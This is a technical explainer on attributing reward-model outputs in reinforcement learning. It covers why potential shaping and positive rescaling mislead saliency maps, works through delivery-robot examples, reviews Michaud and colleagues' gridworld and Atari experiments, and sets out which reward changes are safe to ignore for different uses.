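# Attribution for reward functions that ignores potential shaping and rescaling

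## Reward functions, equivalent rewards and attribution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function sets that reward by giving a number to each step the agent takes. A programmer can write this function in a line or two for a board game, but it is much harder to write for driving a car or answering a question well, so researchers often train a separate model to supply the numbers. One way to find out what that model has learned is attribution, which scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributes to the output.

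An attribution that explains a reward function's values may highlight inputs that make no difference to what an agent would do, because two reward functions can give quite different values and still make exactly the same behaviour best. Image classifiers do not pose this problem.

### Decision processes and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over initial states, the probability P(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s'), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on.

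The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Suppose a delivery robot leaves its depot, earns 2 for reaching the lobby, then earns 10 for handing over a parcel, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the return is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The Q-function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

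Qπ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γVπ(s')]

Vπ(s) = E[Qπ(s, a)]

The first expectation is over next states, and the second is over actions drawn from π. The advantage, Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state.

Suppose the robot can now either set out from the depot or park there, which earns 6 and ends the episode. If its policy is to toss a fair coin, the Q-values are 11 for setting out and 6 for parking, the value of the depot is 8.5, and the advantages are +2.5 and −2.5. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which here means always setting out.

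### Reward models and the case for inspecting them

A reward model is a reward function learned from data, usually a neural network. Even a simple task like putting a peg in a hole usually requires a learned reward when the agent sees only camera pixels (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*). The data can be demonstrations or comparisons. Given demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. For comparisons, people pick the better of two trajectories, and training adjusts the model until the preferred trajectories tend to have the higher return.

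These data often fit more than one reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data, even when the supply is unlimited. For example, no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same expert behaviour.

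Some of this ambiguity is harmless, but a reward model can also be wrong in ways that matter. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adapts an example in which a dashboard light turns on whenever the human driver brakes. A model could learn to reward braking when the light is on and miss whatever made the driver brake. A policy trained on that reward would probably be unsafe.

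One way to test a reward model is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) object that this can take a lot of resources, and that bad behavior is hard to interpret because either the reward or the policy training may be at fault. Good behavior can also be misleading. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward model has learned to rank A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, so the reward model appears correct. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the same reward leads the agent to C, the state the user likes least.

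Checking the reward model against held-out data has a different weakness. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a test set can only show that the reward is accurate on similar data, and optimising a policy shifts the distribution of situations away from that data. Researchers are therefore interested in examining the reward model directly, before any agent trains on it.

Michaud and colleagues also expect rewards to be easier to understand than policies. They borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in an unfamiliar city cannot predict the driver's turns but can predict that they will arrive at the airport. This is more a plausible expectation than a finding, and it concerns the objective itself, so a neural network that represents a simple objective may still be hard to interpret.

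### Potential shaping

Agents learn slowly when rewards are rare, so designers often add rewards for progress, but these are easy to get wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

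In Klassen's toy version, every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of +1, and without discounting the agent can repeat this forever. The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 for each step back. A step back then gives −4, and the round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

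Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward R with

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever Φ is. To see why, add up the shaping terms over the first N steps of a trajectory, with the discounting included:

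[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1, Φ is bounded and the trajectory never ends, then γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, so the shaped return is G − Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its initial state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's expected return, the average of Φ(s₀) over initial states. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change, even among suboptimal ones.

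*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to physics, where the energy needed to move through a conservative force field depends on the end points, not the route.

Potential shaping needs one more condition when episodes end, because γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer vanishes and the agent's actions help determine the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two terminal states. The rewards for entering them are 0 and 100, so the second is better. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0, the shaped rewards become 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The worse state then has the higher shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99.

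Setting Φ(s_N) = 0 wherever a trajectory terminates fixes this problem, because the change in return is then −Φ(s₀) again. The condition also applies to episodes that a time limit cuts short. Dropping the shaping reward on the last step does not help, because the potentials of the states just before the end can then cause the same problem.

To check this with the delivery robot, let Φ be 5 at the depot, 8 in the lobby, and 0 at both terminal states. The reward for reaching the lobby becomes 2 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 4.2, and the reward for the delivery becomes 10 + 0 − 8 = 2. The return is 4.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 6, which is 5 less than before. Parking now returns 6 − 5 = 1, also 5 less. For the coin-tossing policy, the value of the depot falls from 8.5 to 3.5, and the advantages are still +2.5 and −2.5.

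Klassen derives from the Bellman equation that, for any policy π, shaping changes Qπ(s, a) to Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s) and Vπ(s) to Vπ(s) − Φ(s). The advantage is Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), so Φ(s) cancels and shaping never changes the advantage.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also showed a converse: without further assumptions about the MDP, any additive change to the reward other than potential shaping alters the optimal policy for some environment and some reward.

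Shaping is still used to speed up learning, and the potential need not be something a person would recognise. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), the potential is the agent's current estimate of the value function, which changes during training. Shaping can also enter a reward model unintentionally. Jenner and Gleave observe that people giving feedback tend to reward incremental progress, so a model trained on their judgements may learn a shaped version of what they want.

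### Rescaling and the standard equivalence

Positive rescaling multiplies every reward by the same number λ > 0. This multiplies every return by λ, so the ranking of policies again stays the same. A negative λ would reverse the ranking, and λ = 0 would make all policies equally good.

Gleave and colleagues combine the two changes into what serves here as the standard definition. Reward functions R_A and R_B are equivalent if there is a number λ > 0 and a bounded potential Φ such that, for all s, a and s',

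R_B(s, a, s') = λR_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The relation works in both directions, because dividing R_B by λ and then shaping with the potential −Φ/λ gives back R_A. All reward functions related in this way form an equivalence class. When γ is below 1, reward functions that differ by a constant also belong to the same class, because adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential that equals c/(γ − 1) in every state.

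Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for every choice of initial states and transition probabilities. This is a strong guarantee for a reward model that people may reuse in a new environment. If the environment is fixed, more rewards count as equivalent. For example, S'-redistribution moves reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each state and action the same. For language models, it is also harmless to add to the reward a number that depends only on the prompt.

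The guarantee covers optimal policies, which real training may not reach. Jenner and Gleave caution that shaping can make a policy easier or harder to find, so an imperfect learning algorithm may learn different behaviour from two equivalent rewards.

### Four attribution methods

Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers, but the methods apply to any model that turns an input into a number. For a reward model, the input is the transition (s, a, s'), often represented by the pixels of two images.

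**Gradient saliency** scores each input by the size of the output's derivative with respect to that input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where it needs only one backward pass through the network. The resulting maps tend to be noisy at the level of single pixels, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

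**Occlusion** covers part of the input and records how much the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and found that the classifier's probability for the correct class fell when the square hid the object. Michaud and colleagues applied the idea to reward models, but blurred regions of the image instead of covering them.

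*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces **integrated gradients**, which compares the input x with a neutral baseline x', such as a black image. The score of feature i is (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) times the average partial derivative of the model's output F with respect to xᵢ along the straight line from x' to x. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x'). Plain gradients are zero wherever the output has levelled off, even if the feature raised it to that level, and averaging along the line addresses this problem.

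**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A feature's score is a weighted average of the change in output when that feature is added to each possible set of the other features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that, among methods that split an output into a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values meet three natural conditions. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so in practice people approximate the scores.

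Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function. For min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller number, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, regard the preference for one answer over the other as somewhat subjective.

All four methods explain the number a model outputs. According to Michaud and colleagues, this makes them less suitable for reward functions, because they treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by a large constant changes the output enormously but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may redirect the agent even if the output barely changes.

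Suppose the potential in the robot example depended on the colour of the lobby carpet. The reward for entering the lobby would then vary with the colour, and its gradient would make the colour seem important, although the colour would not affect how policies rank. The question is therefore which inputs affect the optimal behaviour, rather than the reward function's numerical output.

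## Why ordinary saliency misleads on reward functions

In the delivery-robot example, let c be the brightness of the lobby carpet on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the lobby's potential be 8 + 4c instead of 8. Reaching the lobby now earns 4.2 + 3.6c, and delivering the parcel earns 2 − 4c, so a saliency map highlights the carpet on both steps. But the return is 4.2 + 3.6c + 0.9 × (2 − 4c) = 6 whatever the value of c. The carpet's effects on the two rewards cancel over the trajectory, which a map of a single transition cannot show.

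### What shaping does to a gradient

Other potentials have the same effect. Suppose that a state is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and that R and Φ are differentiable. Differentiating the shaped reward R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) gives

∂R'/∂s' = ∂R/∂s' + γ∇Φ(s')

∂R'/∂s = ∂R/∂s − ∇Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds γ∇Φ(s') to the map over the next state and subtracts ∇Φ(s) from the map over the current state. These extra terms can look like any image. For an image v of the same size as the state, let Φ(s) be the sum of each pixel's brightness times the matching pixel of v. The gradient of this potential is v in every state, so in a task that never ends, shaping adds γv to every next-state map and −v to every current-state map without changing the optimal policies. If v is a photograph of a cat, the cat is added to every saliency map, and multiplying v by a large enough number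 makes the original saliency invisible.

A nonlinear potential Φ can have unrelated gradients at s and s'. For a single transition between two distinct states, shaping can therefore give the state part of the saliency map any values, including all zeros. It cannot change the gradient with respect to the action, because Φ depends only on the state.

Rescaling is less of a problem because it multiplies the whole map by λ, which leaves the pattern intact. The scale matters mainly when comparing the maps of two reward models, and dividing each map by its largest value removes λ. Adding a constant to every reward does not affect the gradient.

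Switching to another attribution method does not solve the shaping problem. If occlusion blurs part of the next state, the measured change in reward includes γ times the change in Φ. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are additive, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. The shaped reward's scores therefore include those of the shaping terms. With the image potential above and a black baseline, shaping adds γvᵢs'ᵢ to the score of pixel i in the next state under both methods.

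### Moving all the saliency to the other state

Shaping can also change which of the two states appears to matter. Suppose the reward depends only on the next state, so R(s, a, s') = f(s'), and choose the potential Φ = −f/γ. The shaped reward is

R'(s, a, s') = f(s') − f(s') + f(s)/γ = f(s)/γ

The reward R' depends only on the current state s, so its saliency map is blank over the next state s'. The saliency map of R is blank over s, yet the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

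We can check the returns in a small example with three states, A, B and C, where f is 1, 0 and −1 respectively and γ = 0.5. The agent can move from any state to any other or stay where it is, and the task never ends. The original reward is f(s'), the potential is −2, 0 and 2 for A, B and C, and the shaped reward is 2f(s).

Suppose the agent starts in A and stays there. Under the original reward it earns 1 on every step, and its return is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Under the shaped reward it earns 2 on every step, which gives 4. If it instead moves from A to C and stays there, the original return is −2. The shaped reward pays 2 for the first step, because the agent is leaving A, and −2 for each step after that, so the return is 2 − 1 − 0.5 − … = 0. The other cases work the same way:

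| Start | Reward | Go to A and stay | Go to B and stay | Go to C and stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| A | Shaped | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B | Original | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | Shaped | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | Original | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | Shaped | 0 | −2 | −4 |

From each start, shaping changes all three returns by the same amount, −Φ of the starting state. The gaps between the options therefore never change, and going to A is always best.

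We can turn this into a saliency map by describing each state with one input x, equal to 1, 0 or −1, with f(x) = x. The original reward has a gradient of 1 for the next state's x and 0 for the current state's. The shaped reward has gradients of 0 and 2, respectively. Someone who saw only these maps might conclude that one model rewards the agent for where it is going and the other for where it has been.

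The complete swap works only if the task never ends or f is zero at terminal states. Otherwise, the potential of a terminal state must be zero, so shaping can't move the reward for entering that state.

### Why a learned reward may contain shaping

These potentials are contrived, and a reward model might contain very little shaping in practice. But there are reasons to expect more, and they differ between models learned from demonstrations and models learned from preferences.

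Demonstrations do not determine the potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with fixed initial states and transition probabilities, the behaviour of an expert who favours better actions but acts somewhat randomly determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations the expert has no chance of reaching. Earlier results of this kind covered finite tables of states, but this one includes continuous states, where gradients are defined. Two networks could therefore fit the same demonstrations equally well and have quite different saliency maps.

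Training a reward function on people's preferences can build a particular potential into it. The usual method assumes that people prefer whichever piece of a trajectory has more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study what happens if people instead prefer the piece with less regret, meaning the one closer to optimal decisions. In their example task, each step has a reward of −1, so two pieces of trajectory that each last two steps both have a total reward of −2. One leads away from the goal and has a regret of 4, while the other heads straight for it and has a regret of 0. Most people would presumably prefer the second, but under the usual assumption the two are equally good.

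If people do judge by regret, the model learns to approximate the optimal advantage, which is the advantage under an optimal policy. When transitions are deterministic, this is the true reward shaped with Φ = V*, the value of each state under that policy. In the robot example, V* is 11 at the depot and 10 in the lobby. The shaped rewards are 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 11 = 0 for reaching the lobby, 10 − 10 = 0 for the delivery, and 6 − 11 = −5 for parking. An attribution for the delivery would then explain a reward of 0 instead of 10, and its map would include the gradient of V*, which can depend on anything that helps predict future reward.

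It is less clear how closely real reward models follow this pattern, because Knox and colleagues used synthetic preferences in these experiments. They also show that errors in the learned advantage can change the optimal policy, so a learned reward probably mixes harmless shaping with real mistakes. A raw gradient does not separate the two.

### The first saliency maps of reward models

Researchers ran into this problem soon after they started to interpret reward functions. In *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes*, Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos (2019) fitted decision trees to a reward function and ranked its features by global and local importance. For the global ranking they used Gini importance, which measures how much a tree relies on each feature, and for the local ranking they used LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input. They argued that if the two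 rankings agree, people can trust the features as an explanation.

Michaud and colleagues object that a simplified model may leave out the failures that matter for safety. Jenner and Gleave add that the simplified model will usually not be equivalent to the original reward. Agreement between the rankings would not reveal shaping either, because a potential that makes the carpet affect every reward can put the carpet high in both.

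Michaud and colleagues studied neural-network reward models directly, which they believed nobody had done before. They trained each model to predict the environment's true reward on transitions collected by an expert policy. This is easier than learning from noisy human judgements, so the models should be relatively faithful.

Their first environment, CoinFlipGoal, is a small gridworld that the model receives as an 11 × 11 greyscale image. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise. The environment's code checks whether the agent in s' covers a goal that was visible in s, so a model that reproduced this rule faithfully would need both states. The gradient of the learned reward was much larger with respect to s' than to s.

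The researchers therefore guessed that the model had learned a different rule, which outputs 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in s' and 1 otherwise. This rule works in CoinFlipGoal because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. To test the guess, they made transitions by hand. With no goal in the image, the model's output was close to 1, although the correct reward was 0. With two goals, one of which the agent had just reached, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals, the output was negative.

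Work on Atari games supports using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* used counterfactuals to evaluate three types of saliency map and concluded that the maps are better suited to exploring than to explaining. It also reviewed earlier work and found that the explanations people drew from such maps were often impossible to falsify.

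For a reward function, though, the counterfactual test has the same weakness as the saliency map. It compares the model's output with the correct number, and a shaped copy of the true reward would also give the wrong number on most transitions. The handmade images showed which rule the model had learned, but not whether that rule would make an agent behave badly.

To find out, Michaud and colleagues built TwoGoals, a gridworld with a goal in both corners. The learned reward's outputs changed considerably, to about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. The true reward was 1 at a goal and 0 otherwise. In both gridworlds, agents trained on the learned reward still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

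Michaud and colleagues describe this as the reward function getting lucky, but the standard equivalence suggests a more specific explanation. If the outputs were exactly 0 on a goal and −0.1 elsewhere, they would equal 0.1 × (true reward − 1), which would make the two rewards equivalent in a task that never ends. The actual outputs did not match these values exactly, so this explanation is only approximate.

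### Atari games and the returns

The second set of experiments used two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, with a reward of 1 for scoring a point and 0 otherwise. The reward models were convolutional networks that took four stacked 84 × 84 pixel frames as input. Single pixels mean little in these images, so Michaud and colleagues blurred whole regions instead of taking gradients. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) had developed this method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* to study what trained agents respond to. Michaud and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values and two other methods, but found they worked poorly here.

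In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the most salient region was usually the ball. In Seaquest it was the score display, because Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward, so a model can detect a point from the change in digits. Breakout updates the score one step too late for this to work.

The maps correctly predicted how removing the score from the screen would affect the outputs. The Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, and the Seaquest model's became much noisier. The researchers then trained agents for 10 million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured how much true reward the agents collected. All the learned reward models were trained with the score displayed.

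| Environment | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

After the score was removed, the return from the learned reward fell by 24% in Seaquest and by 37% in Breakout, although the saliency maps implied that only the Seaquest reward would suffer. Relative to the true reward, the learned Seaquest reward did better without the score, its most salient feature.

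The table supports only the narrow claim that a large disturbance in a reward model's output need not cause a correspondingly large drop in the agent's performance. The numbers have no error bars, and returns also fell for agents trained on the true reward, even though the change to the screen did not affect that reward. The agents themselves may have been using the score, or results may vary a lot between runs. The learned rewards were also much worse than the true ones in all four cases.

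### Whether the maps are conservative

Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the maps highlight the major differences between rewards but also many irrelevant ones. On this view, an auditor might waste time on a feature that never affects the agent, but would not miss one that does.

A potential can erase a pattern from a gradient map as well as add one, so the map of a single transition may be blank at a feature that matters. Looking at many transitions helps, since no potential can make all their maps blank unless the reward is equivalent to one that depends only on the action. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods may miss problems and create a false sense of security.

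They conclude that interpreting rewards requires a notion of difference that fits the mathematics of reward functions. They suggest EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and positive rescaling, as a possible starting point. It is only a starting point because computing a distance requires a second reward, and the true reward is usually unavailable.

Later work has only partly followed the suggestion. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends converting a reward model into an equivalent one that is easier to read, as Jenner and Gleave do. But new attribution tools still explain the raw output. For example, the software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) splits the raw language-model reward score into contributions from each layer of the network.

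Still, the ordinary gradient maps gave the first clue that the CoinFlipGoal model had learned to reward the absence of visible goals. Michaud and colleagues describe a hypothetical object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to this object and earn nothing under the true reward. The researchers did not build this environment, but the prediction follows from the rule they had confirmed by hand.

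The learned reward is therefore not equivalent to the true one in the standard sense, which has to hold in every environment. The difference was harmless in CoinFlipGoal and TwoGoals only because nothing in those gridworlds could destroy a goal. An attribution designed to ignore any difference that was harmless there would have hidden the fault.

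## Choosing which reward changes to ignore

As the CoinFlipGoal reward showed, whether a difference between two rewards matters depends on what people will use them for. Anyone building an attribution therefore has to decide on the intended use before choosing which differences to ignore.

Skalse and colleagues offer a general rule for deciding which changes to ignore. Two rewards are equivalent for a given use if the object computed from them, such as the optimal policies in a given environment, is the same. The table applies this rule to some common uses, with the discount factor fixed in every row except the second. A transition is unreachable if the agent can never experience it from any initial state.

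| Intended use | Safe changes |
|---|---|
| Find optimal policies when the transition probabilities are unknown | Potential shaping, positive rescaling |
| Find optimal policies when the discount factor is also unknown | Positive rescaling, adding a constant if the task never ends |
| Rank all policies in one known environment | Potential shaping, positive rescaling, S'-redistribution |
| Find only the optimal policies in one known environment | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
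| Train an entropy-regularised agent at a fixed temperature in one known environment | Potential shaping, S'-redistribution |
| Rank gambles over whole trajectories in one known environment | Potential shaping with the same potential in every initial state, positive rescaling, changes to unreachable transitions |
| Predict the returns of whole trajectories in one known environment | Potential shaping with a potential of zero in every initial state, changes to unreachable transitions |

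### Unknown environments

The converse theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that only potential shaping is always safe to add. It assumes no knowledge of the environment, so any action might lead from any state to any other. People usually know more. In a gridworld, for example, the agent cannot teleport between distant squares, even if nobody knows where the walls are. Such knowledge rules out many environments, which could make other additions safe.

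Jenner and colleagues show that partial knowledge of which transitions are possible often does not add to the reward changes that can be ignored. They describe this knowledge with a transition graph, which lists every transition (s, a, s') that might be possible. An environment is compatible with the graph if all its possible transitions are on the list, even if some listed transitions are impossible in it. The graph has distinguishing actions if, whenever a state can lead to two different next states, the list includes a different action for each. Some compatible environment then lets the agent choose between the two. On any graph with distinguishing actions, potential shaping with a bounded potential is still the only additive term that preserves the optimal policies for every reward and every compatible environment.

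To see why, start with a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, and add a term F. Suppose F gives different returns to two endless trajectories from the same state. If the agent can choose between them, one is now better than the other, so F has changed the set of optimal policies. A safe F must therefore give the same return to every endless trajectory from a given state s. Call this return −Φ(s). Taking one step to s' and continuing from there must give the same total:

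F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s') = −Φ(s)

This rearranges to F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

The argument fails if the agent has no control over which trajectory it follows. In the extreme case where every state allows only one action, there is only one policy and any F is safe.

### Known environments

If the transition probabilities are known and will not change, S'-redistribution is also safe. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

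E[R₁(s, a, s')] = E[R₂(s, a, s')]

where the expectation is over the next state s'.

Suppose the delivery robot sets out from the depot and reaches the lobby with probability 0.75 and the loading bay with probability 0.25. It earns 2 in either case and can then deliver the parcel as usual, so setting out is worth 11 and parking is worth 6, as before. If the robot instead earns 4 for reaching the lobby and −4 for reaching the loading bay, the expected reward is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2, so setting out is still worth 11.

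The two rewards would have very different attributions. The original reward for setting out does not depend on where the robot arrives, so an attribution over the next state would highlight nothing. The redistributed reward differs by 8 between the lobby and the loading bay, so an attribution would highlight whatever distinguishes the two places.

This difference is harmless only while the probabilities stay the same. If building work forces the robot to go to the loading bay every time, setting out is still worth 11 under the original reward, but only −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 under the redistributed one. Parking is worth 6, so the two rewards now have different optimal policies.

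S'-redistribution also allows any change to the reward of a transition with zero probability. If every action has only one possible outcome, it allows no other changes.

Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, positive rescaling and S'-redistribution. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

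This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each transition's weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. If two such sums rank all policies the same way, they must agree up to a positive factor and a constant. After rescaling, the difference between the two rewards therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return. By the argument used for F above, this difference must equal γΦ(s') − Φ(s) on average over next states. The remainder averages to zero for each state and action, so it is S'-redistribution.

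Someone who needs only the optimal policies can ignore more reward changes. Suppose the robot can also throw the parcel away, for a reward of 1. Raising this reward to 10 does not change the optimal policy, because setting out is worth 11. But throwing the parcel away is now better than parking, so an agent that sometimes misses the best action may do something much worse. An attribution that ignored this change would not reveal this risk. Skalse and colleagues note that learning algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

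Researchers sometimes use changes that preserve only the optimal policies. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust an exploration bonus when it would change which actions are best. The adjusted bonus can still favour some policies over others, so it need not be potential shaping. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, agents did better with the adjusted bonus than with the original. Earlier methods that preserve the optimal policies did not improve on the original bonus.

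### What policies, comparisons and returns reveal

The same analysis applies to the data used to train a reward model. Some changes to the reward can't be detected from demonstrations or comparisons, which is harmless if all of those changes are safe for the intended use.

Skalse and colleagues arrange data sources and uses of the reward in a lattice, a diagram that shows which ones determine the reward more precisely. Anything computed from an object leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the object does. For example, S'-redistribution does not change Q-functions, so it cannot be detected from a policy computed from a Q-function either.

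Shaping changes the return of each whole trajectory by −Φ(s₀), so it leaves exact returns unchanged only if the potential Φ is zero in every initial state. Comparisons between whole trajectories reveal slightly less than exact returns, because adding the same number to every return does not affect them. For shaping to leave these comparisons unchanged, Φ only needs to have the same value in every initial state.

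Comparisons between fragments of trajectories can reveal shaping completely. A fragment of n steps stops partway through a trajectory, so its shaped return also includes γⁿΦ(s_n), which depends on where it stops. Unlimited noisy comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, assuming that people compare fragments by their returns and that some comparisons include an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If all the fragments have the same length, the comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every reward.

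It may be surprising that noise helps here. In the usual model, the probability of preferring fragment 2 to fragment 1 is

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, people choose the better fragment 73% of the time if the returns differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. The rate of mistakes therefore reveals the size of the difference. Without noise, people choose the better fragment every time, so the data reveal only the order.

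The order of the rewards alone may not be enough to find an optimal policy. Suppose an agent chooses once between a guaranteed reward of 2 and a coin toss that gives 3 or 0. The guaranteed reward is better, because the coin toss is worth 1.5 on average. Squaring the rewards keeps them in the same order but makes the coin toss the better choice, because it now gives 9 or 0, an average of 4.5, while the guaranteed reward is 4.

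Demonstrations reveal less about the reward than noisy comparisons do. Optimal policies leave the most ambiguity because they show only which actions are best. Policies that favour better actions but sometimes choose worse ones are more informative, for the same reason noisy comparisons are. These policies determine the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution.

Combining some data sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than using either alone. For example, Q-functions show potential shaping but not S'-redistribution, while the returns of whole trajectories can show S'-redistribution but not all potential shaping.

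### Rescaling and temperature

Positive rescaling does not affect optimal policies, but it does affect many agents trained in practice. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. At each step, the agent receives

R(s, a, s') + αH(π(s))

where H is the entropy of the policy in state s, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly over the actions. The temperature α controls the size of the bonus. The best policy under this objective, known as a soft-optimal policy, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q includes the bonuses from later steps.

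In the robot's original choice between setting out and parking, there are no later decisions and so no later bonuses. The Q-values are 11 and 6. With a temperature of 5, the probability of setting out is

1 / (1 + exp(−(11 − 6)/5)) = 73%

Doubling every reward raises this probability to 88%. Dividing every reward by 10 lowers it to 52%, so the robot chooses almost at random. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves it at 73%.

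Multiplying the reward by λ has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by λ, because λR + αH = λ(R + (α/λ)H). Potential shaping still leaves the action probabilities unchanged, because it subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s.

The problem extends beyond entropy bonuses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that any continuous rule for turning rewards into policies must give the same policy for every reward if it ignores positive rescaling. Shrinking a reward towards zero would leave its policy unchanged, so by continuity that policy must be the same as the policy for a reward of zero. The result does not apply to optimal policies because they can change abruptly as the reward changes.

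An attribution for an entropy-regularised agent can divide out the scale to show the relative importance of inputs, but it should also report the scale, or explain R/α instead of R. Otherwise, it could give the same explanation for an agent that almost always delivers the parcel and one that acts nearly at random. Language-model training often uses a related penalty, so the reward scale matters there too.

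### What training leaves undetermined

If the data cannot determine some part of the reward, something else must determine it. Suppose the data determine only that the expected reward for setting out is 2. A simple reward model stores one number for reaching the lobby and another for reaching the loading bay, and gradient descent adjusts both to fit the data.

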